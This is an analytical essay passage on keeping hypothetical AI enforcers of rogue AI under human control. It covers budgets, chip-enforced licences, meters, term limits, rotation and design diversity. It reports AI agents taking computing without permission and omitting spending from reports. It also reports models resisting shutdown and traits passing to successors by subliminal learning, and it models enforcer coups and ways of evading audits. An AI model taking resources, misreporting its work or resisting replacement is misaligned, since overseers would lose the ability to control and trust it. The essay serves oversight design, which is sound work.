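McMahon and Slantchev also doubt that the dilemma is as general as it looks. A general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies, so he has to win twice. Let *S* be the general's strength (his competence multiplied by his resources) and *T* the enemy's strength, with the ruler's own guard set at 1. A coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the general beats the enemy with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). If the enemy loses, he gets 1 as ruler or a smaller benefit *b* as a loyal general. If a coup costs him *c*, he stays loyal when

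*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ [*S*/(*S* + 1)] × [*S*/(*S* + *T*)] − *c*.

With *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3, the values in their charts, a general of strength 4 stays loyal against an enemy of strength 4, because loyalty is worth 0.125 to him and a coup 0.1. He rebels if the enemy's strength is 1, because loyalty is then worth 0.2 and a coup 0.34.

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can avoid this by matching the general's resources to it. With these values, she can safely give him a strength of up to 2.2 against the weak enemy and 4.5 against the strong one. The dilemma returns if only the general knows how strong the enemy is. If she overestimates the enemy, she may fund a coup. If she underestimates it and limits the general to 2.2, he stays loyal but wins only 35 per cent of the time, whereas with a strength of 4 he would win 50 per cent of the time. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the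 danger comes from uncertainty about the threat and not from the threat itself.

Officials in charge of enforcers would probably learn most of what they know about rogue lineages from the enforcers themselves. An enforcer that expects its budget to shrink if the threat does has a reason to exaggerate the threat.

The model may also understate the risk from enforcers because it assumes that a coup leaves the general no stronger against the enemy. An enforcer that seized the world's data centres would be much stronger. In the original model, an enforcer that cares only about defeating rogue systems (*b* = 1) would never rebel. But suppose that its strength is 4, the rogue systems' strength is 40, and a successful takeover would raise its own strength to 60. If it stays loyal, it wins 9 per cent of the time. A takeover is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.18, twice as much. These numbers are invented,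 but they show how a serious threat could push an enforcer with sound goals towards a coup.

### Two-year budgets and annual army laws

The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies but limits each appropriation for them to two years. Voters elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so no Congress can fund the army far beyond its own term. The navy has no such limit, since the framers mostly feared a standing army.

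The English Parliament controlled the army's legal powers as well as its money. In 1689 the Bill of Rights declared a standing army in peacetime illegal without Parliament's consent. The first Mutiny Act, passed the same year, let officers court-martial soldiers for mutiny and desertion, but it was set to expire after a few months. Parliament then renewed the power, usually for a year at a time, for most of the next two centuries.

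These rules changed what happened if politicians did nothing, but they did not make the army shrink. Parliament let the Mutiny Act lapse for several years from 1698, and a smaller army carried on without it. Government lawyers also weakened the American limit by deciding in 1904 that it covered the upkeep of troops but not their weapons. In 1948 the attorney general relied on that opinion to approve open-ended funding for military aircraft. Congress did cut off money for combat in Indochina in 1973, but American ground troops had already left Vietnam.

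### Quotas, licences and meters

Budget controls can keep an enforcer weak, but officials who can reliably cut off a disobedient enforcer can also safely allow a stronger one, because the threat of being cut off raises the cost of a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, raising that cost from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the strength that a ruler can safely allow against the weak enemy from 2.2 to 3.3.

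An agency could start with a compute quota, such as 10,000 chip-hours a day. The cloud company would refuse to run anything beyond it, so the limit would not depend on the enforcer's cooperation. The quota would have to fall as software became more efficient, since otherwise an enforcer could improve its own code and grow stronger without exceeding the quota.

The next step is to have the chips run the enforcer only while it holds a current licence, signed by, say, three of five officials who keep their signing keys off the network. The enforcer would then stop if humans did nothing, whereas an off switch requires them to notice a problem and act. (Retiring the enforcer on a set date is a separate measure.) A shorter licence limits the damage from an enforcer that turns bad just after renewal, which could use up to 300,000 chip-hours under a 30-day licence but only 10,000 under a one-day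 licence.

However, short licences give rogue systems a new target. If every enforcer had to renew its licence daily, anyone who blocked the officials' messages for a day would shut down all of them. The agency could instead use 30-day licences and renew a thirtieth of them each day. Blocking renewals for three days would then disable only a tenth of the enforcers.

Quotas and licences work only on machines that check them, so the agency would also need meters that the enforcer cannot alter. Electricity meters, firewalls and the cloud company's billing records all measure computing independently of the enforcer's reports, and officials could investigate any gap between those measurements and the reports. Keeping the meters out of the enforcer's reach could be difficult, because it needs wide network access to do its job.

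Finally, the enforcer would hand over everything it seized, including machines, money and passwords, to a separate custodian, who would return it to its owners. Without this rule, an enforcer could make up for a small budget by seizing more property.

### An enforcer that funds itself

If an enforcer captures computing worth 20 per cent of its budget each quarter and keeps half of it, its budget grows by 10 per cent a quarter. After *n* quarters the budget is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times its original size, so it doubles in log 2/log 1.1, or about 7.3, quarters. The table shows how strongly the growth depends on the share the enforcer keeps.

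| Share of captured computing kept | Growth per quarter | Quarters to double | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Never | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2% | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 20% | 3.8 | 38.3 |

Humans lose most of their control long before the enforcer is 38 times its original size. Once its budget has doubled, half of it is captured computing, so if officials withdrew everything they had granted, the enforcer would still be as large as when it started. Enforcers could also grow much faster than in this example. One that each week captured computing equal to 20 per cent of its budget, and kept half of what it captured, would double in under two months.

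To keep growing at this rate, an enforcer needs a growing supply of infected machines, so one that was winning would eventually run out of machines to capture. A rule that lets enforcers keep what they seize would then reward them for letting outbreaks spread and for treating healthy machines as infected, just as a kill count would.

### Police and soldiers with their own income

American police have had a similar incentive since the 1980s, when Congress and many states let them keep much of the property they seized in drug cases. They can often keep it without a conviction. Federal forfeitures rose from $27 million in 1984 to $556 million in 1993.

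Baicker and Jacobson's *Finders Keepers* (2007) found that police made more drug arrests when they benefited from seizures. It also found that heroin prices rose, which suggests that the extra policing made drugs more costly to supply, as legislators had intended. According to the 2004 working paper of the same name, police in the five states with the best data seized about $4.65 per resident each year, or 6 per cent of the $77 per resident that counties spent on police. Where state law let police keep 10 percentage points more of what they seized, they seized 19 cents more per resident under that law, an increase of about a sixth. They seized a further 9 cents per resident in states where counties did little to take the money back.

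Drug arrests responded only in the states where police actually kept the money. There, the same 10 points were associated with about 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 residents, or 4 per cent, and a larger share of the arrests were for possession rather than dealing. This is consistent with police looking for cash, which buyers carry. Baicker and Jacobson mention that New York City police in the 1980s had orders to put roadblocks on the southbound lanes of a motorway, where they could catch buyers with money, rather than on the northbound lanes, where they could catch sellers with drugs.

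The seizure figures come from comparing only five states, whose sharing rules did not change during the study, so other differences between the states could explain part of the result. The arrest pattern is more persuasive because arrests varied with the money police actually kept, rather than the share they were legally entitled to.

Counties also cut police budgets by roughly a dollar for each dollar that police had seized through the federal programme the year before, although estimates range from 95 cents to $1.55. Officials could similarly reduce an enforcer's grant by the amount of captured computing it kept. This works only while the grant is larger than the captured computing.

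Passing seized assets to the state also gives the government a stake in seizures. Counties with larger deficits took back more of the money police seized. Marginal Revolution's *To Serve and Collect* (2018) describes a study by Michael Makowsky, Thomas Stratmann and Alex Tabarrok, which found that revenue from fines and forfeitures rose faster with drug arrests than with arrests for violent crime, and faster with drug arrests of black and Hispanic people than of white people. Officials whose treasury profited from captured computing might likewise want more raids, so the custodian should return the computing to its owners and not pass it to the state.

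Myanmar's armed forces have raised money on a much larger scale. They set up two conglomerates in the 1990s, and a United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2019 that these owned at least 120 businesses. The mission concluded that the income strengthened the army's independence from elected civilians. In February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government. The companies would have kept money coming in even if parliament had cut the army's budget, but they may not have caused the coup, since the constitution also reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army and let it run its own affairs.

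### AI agents that took computing without permission

An AI agent called ROME used computing for its own activities without anyone asking it to, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that built it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* links the team to the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME was learning to complete programming tasks by trial and error when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs and coincided with ROME running code.

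The team found in the logs that ROME had used some of the chips provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing calculations. It had also opened a remote connection to a computer outside the company. Neither activity was mentioned in its instructions or needed for its tasks. The team calls them side effects of the training.

The incident is weak evidence that AI agents want resources. The team does not report how much computing ROME diverted or whether it used what it earned, and Live Science cautions against interpreting the mining as a conscious decision. The incident is better evidence for external metering of computing use, because the first warning came from the firewall rather than the team's own measurements of training progress.

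In another case, an OpenAI model ran out of funds during a coding task and spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*). The loss was probably small, because test cryptocurrency is normally worthless outside software development. But the model left the spending out of its report, so an official relying on it would have thought that the model had stayed within its budget.

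*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that criminals built to take over poorly protected AI models and use them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The case suggests that an enforcer seeking more computing could find some, but it isn't evidence of what agents do unprompted, because people gave this agent its job.

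### Budgets in an emergency

Officials would face pressure to suspend all these limits during a serious outbreak. The Feed and Forage Act of 1861 already makes a similar exception for the US armed forces. It lets them buy necessities such as food, fuel and transport before Congress has voted the money, but only those the act lists and only for the current year's needs.

An agency could write a similar exception for enforcers in advance. For example, officials might grant an extra 100,000 chip-hours at the start of an emergency and half the previous amount at each renewal. The total could never exceed 200,000 chip-hours, however many times they renewed the grant. During a long outbreak, enforcers could get more only if legislators voted for it.

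The period after an emergency may be the most dangerous. In the example from McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general with a strength of 4 is loyal while the enemy's strength is 4 and rebels once it falls to 1. Officials who raise an enforcer's budget to fight an outbreak should therefore withdraw the extra computing as the outbreak recedes, without waiting for a formal end to the emergency. An enforcer that foresees the cut has a reason to act before it comes. McMahon and Slantchev discuss a theory that armies block transitions to democracy for this reason, expecting the new government to need them less. They doubt this theory, since an army that can still threaten a coup gives the government good reason to keep paying it. That would keep the peace, but the army would then control its own budget.

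### When the enforcer keeps the accounts

Officials might also come to rely on enforcers to keep the accounts, since AI is good at tracking millions of transactions between machines. Random inspections, like those proposed for chips, could still catch some false accounting. If an enforcer claims to have returned every machine it seized but secretly controls 10 per cent of them, auditors who inspect 29 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that it still controls.

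An audit like this covers only the machines that the enforcer reports seizing. Electricity meters at the agency's own data centre would not detect unreported machines, because those run in someone else's building. Officials could look for them everywhere, but that would revive the argument for monitoring all computing. An easier check is to record the enforcer's network connections, since it has to communicate with seized machines to use them. This fails if the enforcer can run a full copy of itself on a seized machine and leave that copy to work alone.

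### Whether humans could afford to cut the budget

A government that cuts its enforcers' budget also helps the rogue systems. In the earlier contest model, if enforcers were doing just enough to keep a rogue lineage from growing, halving their effort would let it grow by a third each round. An enforcer that knew this might not believe a threat to cut its funding.

The threat to cut off an enforcer is more credible if no single enforcer is essential. With ten separately funded groups, cutting off one would reduce the total effort by a tenth, and the lineage would grow by about 5 per cent a round. Officials could prevent that growth by giving each of the other nine groups a ninth more resources, if those groups had not joined the disobedient one.

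Enforcers could also respond to a cut in resources, or try to get a larger budget, by working less hard. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that armies can betray a ruler by failing to fight rebels as well as by staging a coup. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler. No one knows whether enforcers would survive a victory by rogue systems, but officials would find it hard to tell an enforcer that was holding back from one that faced a difficult opponent.

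Enforcers could also make up a shortfall by seizing more, as police do to a small extent. In Baicker and Jacobson's data, an extra dollar of police spending in mayoral election years, when budgets tend to rise for reasons unrelated to crime, reduced seizures by about 6 cents. Cutting a dollar might raise them by about the same amount.

Humans can cut an enforcer's budget more safely if they have other defences. In the earlier patching example, the lineage shrank even though enforcers won only a third of their contests, the same share they would win if officials halved the enforcers' effort.

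## Fixed terms and scheduled replacement

Officials who cannot safely cut an enforcer's budget can still limit how long it serves. Proposals for fixed terms tend to treat three different measures as one. A restart stops the enforcer and starts the same model again without the conversations and notes it had built up. Rotation moves the enforcer to another post, where it keeps its memory but deals with different people, machines and opponents. Replacement retires the model and installs another.

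The table applies these measures to the four explanations for the seized data centre.

| Cause of the seizure | Restart | Rotation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad values from training | No effect | No effect | Helps if the new model lacks the fault |
| Operators copied the loosest enforcers | Helps only if it restores the original mix | No effect | Helps only if the new models don't come from the current population |
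| Lessons from notes and messages | Helps if the notes go too | Cuts off the source but keeps the lessons | Helps if the successor doesn't get the notes |
| Officials widened the mandate | No effect | No effect | No effect |

None of the measures returns what an enforcer has seized. If an enforcer's budget grows by 10 per cent a quarter, a one-year term limits it to 1.46 times its starting size, but the successor will start with that larger budget unless officials cancel the old enforcer's keys and take back the machines. The successor may not give these up unless told to, since many models in the experiment by Menon and colleagues kept the bad investments they had inherited.

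### Restoring the original mix every three rounds

In the earlier example, expansive enforcers start at 10 per cent of the population and have a copying advantage of 1.2. Their share rises to 16.1 per cent after three rounds. If operators restore the original mix every three rounds, the share never exceeds about 16 per cent. Without restoration, it would reach 96 per cent after 30 rounds.

Suppose operators instead replace every enforcer after three rounds with a copy from the current population. The new population starts at 16.1 per cent and changes from there just as the old one would have. The agency has kept to its term limit, since no enforcer has served more than three rounds, but the replacements have not reversed any of the drift.

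The right length for a term depends on how fast the population drifts. The earlier limit of 2 per cent on violations corresponds to an expansive share of 25 per cent, at which point the ratio of expansive to restrained enforcers has tripled from 1:9 to 1:3. The population passes this limit in the seventh round if the advantage is 1.2, and in the third if it is 1.5. In the second case, officials would have to restore the mix every two rounds. They would need to estimate the advantage before setting a safe term.

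Restoration also has to be nearly complete. If half of each term's rise carries over into the next, the second term starts at 13.1 per cent instead of 10, and the share passes 25 per cent by the end of the fourth. It eventually moves between about 20 and 30 per cent. Limiting how much successors inherit is a separate problem from keeping and checking a clean version.

### How successors can inherit from unrelated data

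Reviewers can remove expansive conduct from the logs that train a successor, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, suggests that this may not always be enough. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

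Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with about 25,800 number sequences and a teacher that favoured cats. One student was trained through a very small add-on to its weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and named the cat 87 per cent of the time. Another, whose training could change all its weights, did so 3 per cent of the time.

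The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recall that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric reason why a shared base could matter. Let *d* be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and *u* the change that training makes to the student. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

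|*u* − *d*|² − |*d*|² = |*u*|² − 2*u*·*d*.

This is negative, meaning that the student moves closer to the teacher, if *u*·*d* is greater than |*u*|²/2. A small step only has to tilt slightly in the teacher's direction. If *u* is a tenth as long as *d*, the cosine of the angle between them has to exceed only 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A student that starts from a different model lacks this advantage, because the same change in its weights may have nothing to do with owls.

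In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher model to love an animal shifted its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learned a similar shift. They think the trait rarely crosses between models because different models represent the same concept differently.

A shared base makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference exceeded every control student's in 97 per cent of runs, and the median rise in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points.

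Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it vanished when training could change all the weights, and that it depended heavily on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when its opening instructions called it Qwen, as they had in training, but in only 20 per cent when they called it ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is fragile. It also gives an agency reason to worry about testing, because an auditor who used different instructions from those in training might miss an inherited trait.

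Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. They found that more training examples and other ways of keeping a student close to its starting point also strengthened the transfer. Training that changes all the weights needed far more data, but a large agency's logs might supply it. As a precaution, an agency might penalise a successor for moving too far from an approved model during training, but their result suggests this could make the successor absorb more of a hidden trait.

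Dubiński and colleagues passed on a more harmful trait than a love of owls, a tendency to cheat. Their teacher model played chess against a program that it could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They steered the teacher's internal activity until it tried to hack every game, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The training used the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens as well as the numbers themselves. The students tried to hack 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for men's names. An enforcer might similarly pass on a habit that appears only in certain cases, which a short test could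 easily miss.

Researchers had deliberately given these teachers strong traits, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much a slight, accidental drift would carry over. Logs also contain meaningful text, which gives a trait more ways to spread than numbers do. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment transferred most strongly when the training text came from the teacher's own model family, but still transferred substantially when other models had written it.

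Training successors without any output from current enforcers is safest, but the successors would then learn nothing from the enforcers' experience. Partial remedies exist. A method in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the transfer of traits while keeping much of what the training was meant to teach. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes in a student's weights, without access to the training data. Both methods would need to be tested on traits that are harder to notice than a favourite animal.

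### Rotation and bribery

Rotation breaks up an enforcer's relationships without changing the model. An enforcer that spends months in one network might come to tolerate a rogue lineage that gives it tips about other lineages, or do favours for the operators who rate its work. Governments rotate officials for much the same reason.

The economist Klaus Abbink tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in his working paper *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published in 2004. Students in Bonn played the roles of firms and public officials for 30 rounds. A firm could send a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm but took 3 talers (the experiment's currency) from each of the 16 other participants.

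If the firm paid a bribe of 6 talers and the official made the harmful decision, each ended the round with 48 talers, compared with 36 each for an honest decision without a bribe. But an official who took the bribe and decided honestly got 54. Her only financial reason to keep her side of the bargain was the hope of further bribes, and pairing firms and officials at random in every round largely removed that hope. The average bribe fell from 2.93 talers with fixed pairs to 1.65 with random pairing, and the share of harmful decisions fell from 43 to 14 per cent.

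Later experiments mostly agree on how rotation affects officials, but less on how it affects the people who bribe them. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* that rotation reduced how often officials accepted bribes but not how many firms offered them. In Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020), officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when paired with strangers.

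There is little good evidence from outside the laboratory. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (Bergin, 2023) reviews the use of rotation by customs services. Moldova's customs service reported that after it moved 80 per cent of the staff at one office, the office collected more in a week than it had in the previous month. But in Serbia, corrupt networks adapted quickly to new border crossings. The paper also describes a model in which rotation can increase corruption, because a middleman who stays in place befriends each new official and sells the connection to many clients.

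Rotation would probably work less well on enforcers than on the students in Abbink's experiment. It deters bribery partly because a firm cannot predict how a new official will behave. If every enforcer is a copy of the same model, a rogue system that finds a message that works on one can expect it to work on the next. Shared notes could also keep a corrupt arrangement going, as a middleman can, because they stay behind when enforcers move. And an enforcer that takes its own notes with it may spread bad habits to a post that didn't have them.

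### Restarts and scheduled recovery

Engineers have long restarted software that shows no sign of failure, because programs that run for months can gradually fill up memory or accumulate small errors until they crash. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) proposed stopping such a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state, preferably when few people were using it. This removes faults that built up while the program was running, but not faults in the program itself. Restarting an AI enforcer would likewise leave any flaw in its weights.

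Frequent restarts interrupt the service, while rare ones let faults build up. Dohi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, derived schedules that minimise the expected cost. A simpler calculation shows the trade-off for enforcers. Let each restart cost *R*, and let the daily harm from drift be *k* times the number of days since the last one. Over a term of *T* days, the average daily cost is

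*R*/*T* + *kT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*k*). If *R* is 50 and *k* is 1, the best term is 10 days. A restart that costs four times as much only doubles it, to 20.

Scheduled recovery can also protect a system from deliberate attack. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a service that runs on several servers and gives correct results even if software errors or an attacker make some of them behave arbitrarily. Every server undergoes recovery at regular intervals, whether or not it is known to have failed. The system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime as long as fewer than a third of the servers are faulty within one short window. The recoveries had little effect on its speed.

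If an attacker corrupts two of 100 servers each day and none are recovered, 34 are corrupt on day 17 and the guarantee fails. If operators recover ten servers a day in turn, each server is recovered every ten days and no more than about 20 are corrupt at once. An agency could use the same schedule for enforcers that vote on important decisions, and it would not need to detect drift first. However, an attacker with a message that corrupts every copy of a model could exceed the one-third limit in minutes. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker can lengthen the window by flooding the system with traffic, though the system can detect this and respond.

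### What developers do with retired models

AI developers already replace their models, but not to prevent drift. Anthropic retires old models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their retirement and keeps a report with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Paying customers can still use it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, although retired models normally leave public use.

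Keeping the weights would help an agency too. Investigators could study a retired enforcer if its faults were discovered later, and officials could bring it back if its successor was worse. But the archive would hold working copies of systems built to break into machines, possibly including some that had gone wrong, and a thief or a disloyal enforcer would need to copy only one file to bring a retired system back.

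### The costs of changing enforcers

The most obvious drawback of replacement is lost knowledge. A new enforcer may not know which hospital servers fail when restarted, or which alarms are usually false, and could harm bystanders while it learns. Its predecessor's notes would help, but they could also pass on any drift in its values. In Vaid's experiment, ordinary notes passed on little or no cheating, so officials could reasonably hand over facts about machines and known flaws but leave out advice on how to deal with officials or owners. They would still have to check the notes for messages planted by rogue systems.

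Handovers also leave gaps. If every enforcer stops for three hours on the same day, a lineage that doubles hourly can grow eightfold. If 1,000 enforcers serve staggered 30-day terms with the same three-hour gap, only about four are inactive at any moment. But with staggered terms, newcomers always work alongside older enforcers and can copy their conduct. Replacing everyone at once breaks that contact, so it may be worth doing occasionally, when there is no outbreak and humans can cover the gap. Both approaches need planning. Bergin mentions customs staff in El Salvador who lacked the access they needed after a badly planned rotation, which caused widespread delays.

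A rogue AI lineage that knows when the policing AIs will be replaced can hide until the handover and then spread. Keeping the dates secret helps only until they leak. For example, a Mexican customs official sold a confidential rotation schedule to organised criminals.

An enforcer that knows its last day has more reason to abuse its mandate as that day approaches. Suppose it values each day of service at 2 and can gain 2 by abusing its mandate once, with an even chance that officials catch and dismiss it. With ten days left after today, abuse would lose it an average of 10 in future service, so it behaves. With one day left after today the average loss is 1, and on the last day it is zero, so it gains from abuse on the last two days. Officials could instead retire each enforcer with a probability of 1 per cent a day. An enforcer would then always expect about 99 more days, but 37 per cent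 would still be serving after 100 days. A maximum term would limit long service but bring back a known last day, though few enforcers would reach it. Uncertainty can also encourage abuse, since officials who don't know their next post may take what they can from their present one.

Enforcers might also refuse to be replaced. In experiments, some current models have resisted their own shutdown, and some have resisted the shutdown of other models. An agency should therefore not rely on an outgoing enforcer to hand over its keys, or on other enforcers to remove it. Licences that expire unless humans renew them make both unnecessary, provided that the chips enforce them. Long service makes resistance more dangerous, because an enforcer that has held a post for years may be the only one able to do the job. Frequent replacement keeps potential successors in practice and regularly shows officials,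 while the stakes are low, whether they can still remove an enforcer.

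## Using enforcers of different designs

Replacing enforcers at intervals does little about a flaw that every enforcer on duty shares. If they are all copies of one model, a copy checking another's work may overlook mistakes it would have made itself. An agency could instead buy enforcers from several developers, in the hope that when one misjudges a case or starts to drift, the others will notice and stop it. This works only if the designs rarely make the same error on the same case, which is called a common failure. If two designs each err once in 100 cases and their errors are unrelated, both err on the same case only once in 10,000.

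Software engineers have used this reasoning since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Some systems use only two versions and treat disagreement as a warning. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Enforcers may have no such safe response. If two enforcers disagree about a hospital server, either isolating it or leaving it alone could harm patients.

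### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor, which is somewhat like deciding whether to destroy a suspected rogue system. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

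Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases.

But two or more programs failed in the same case 1,255 times, whereas their individual failure rates imply only about 127 such cases if failures were independent. Two programs failed in 551 of the 1,255 cases, three in 343, and four or more in 361. One of the Virginia programs failed in 323 cases. One of the Irvine programs failed in all 323, although it failed in fewer than one case in 1,000 overall.

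About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry rather than the specification.

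They rejected the assumption of independence for this problem, warned that the result might not extend to others, and advised against relying on the method in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. They did not dismiss voting, which still removed over 90 per cent of failures. In a million cases, the average program failed about 700 times, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about once, so the improvement was much smaller than advocates of voting had promised. The results varied a lot, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

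Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said its student programmers had worked casually, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and such a small problem left little room for diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

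In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They argued that UCLA's specification was longer because it told programmers which algorithms to use, and that this reduced diversity. Counting identical faults also doesn't test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

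The reply is convincing on independence, but the experiments used students and small programs, so they don't show how professional teams would do on a large system.

### Why hard cases defeat separate designs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. Let *θ*(*x*) be the difficulty of case *x*, meaning the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that case with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all cases gives

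P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term on the right is the square of the average failure rate, which would be the whole answer if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that every enforcer fails one time in ten on the same 10 per cent of cases and never on the rest. Each then has an average failure rate of 1 per cent. If their failures were independent, two enforcers would both fail in 0.01 per cent of cases. They actually both fail in 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1 per cent, which is ten times as often. This is because one enforcer fails only if the case is hard, which raises the other's chance of failing from 1 to 10 per cent. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of landing an aircraft in severe wind shear, which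 is harder to program for than level flight in good weather, whoever writes the program.

Adding more designs helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, with an assumed spread of difficulty, getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions instead of the five needed under independence. Adding voters can even raise the failure rate if some cases fool most designs. For example, if one case in 1,000 fools each design with probability 0.6 and the others fool none, a single enforcer fails in 0.06 per cent of cases, a majority vote of three in 0.065 per cent, and a majority vote of a very large number in nearly 0.1 per cent.

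The formula also assumes that cases arrive at random, but a rogue lineage can choose what enforcers see. If it learned to present only the hard 10 per cent of cases, two enforcers would both fail 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. After 69 different attempts, the lineage would have an even chance of getting past both at least once.

### Methods that fail on different cases

Developers can try to make designs differ on purpose, by using different training data, architectures or methods of detection. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the formula to this case. If *θ<sub>A</sub>* and *θ<sub>B</sub>* are the difficulties of a case under methods *A* and *B*, then

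P(both fail) = E[*θ<sub>A</sub>*] E[*θ<sub>B</sub>*] + Cov(*θ<sub>A</sub>*, *θ<sub>B</sub>*).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the table, 10 per cent of cases are hard for each method, and an enforcer still fails on a hard case one time in ten.

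| Cases that are hard for both methods | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 times as often |
| 5% | 0.05% | 5 times as often |
| 1% | 0.01% | The same |
| None | Never | Better |

Enforcers of different designs will therefore fail together less often than independence would predict only if their hard cases overlap very little. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming this for a real system. They think it is reasonable to expect some benefit from deliberately making designs different, but a very different method may also be worse, and its extra failures can outweigh the benefit.

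The error rates depend on how the enforcers combine their decisions. Suppose that two designs each miss 1 per cent of rogue systems and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, with the same pattern of hard cases as before. If either may act alone, they miss 0.1 per cent of rogue systems but act against 1.9 per cent of harmless ones. If both must agree, they miss 1.9 per cent of rogue systems but act against 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. An agency could let either enforcer pause a suspicious program but require both to agree before anyone deletes it.

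Diversity can also make majority voting worse. Suppose that designs *A* and *B* always fail on one particular 1 per cent of cases, *B* and *C* on another, and *A* and *C* on a third. Each design fails in 2 per cent of cases, but a majority of the three fails in 3 per cent. An agency would have to know which cases each design fails on, as well as how often it fails.

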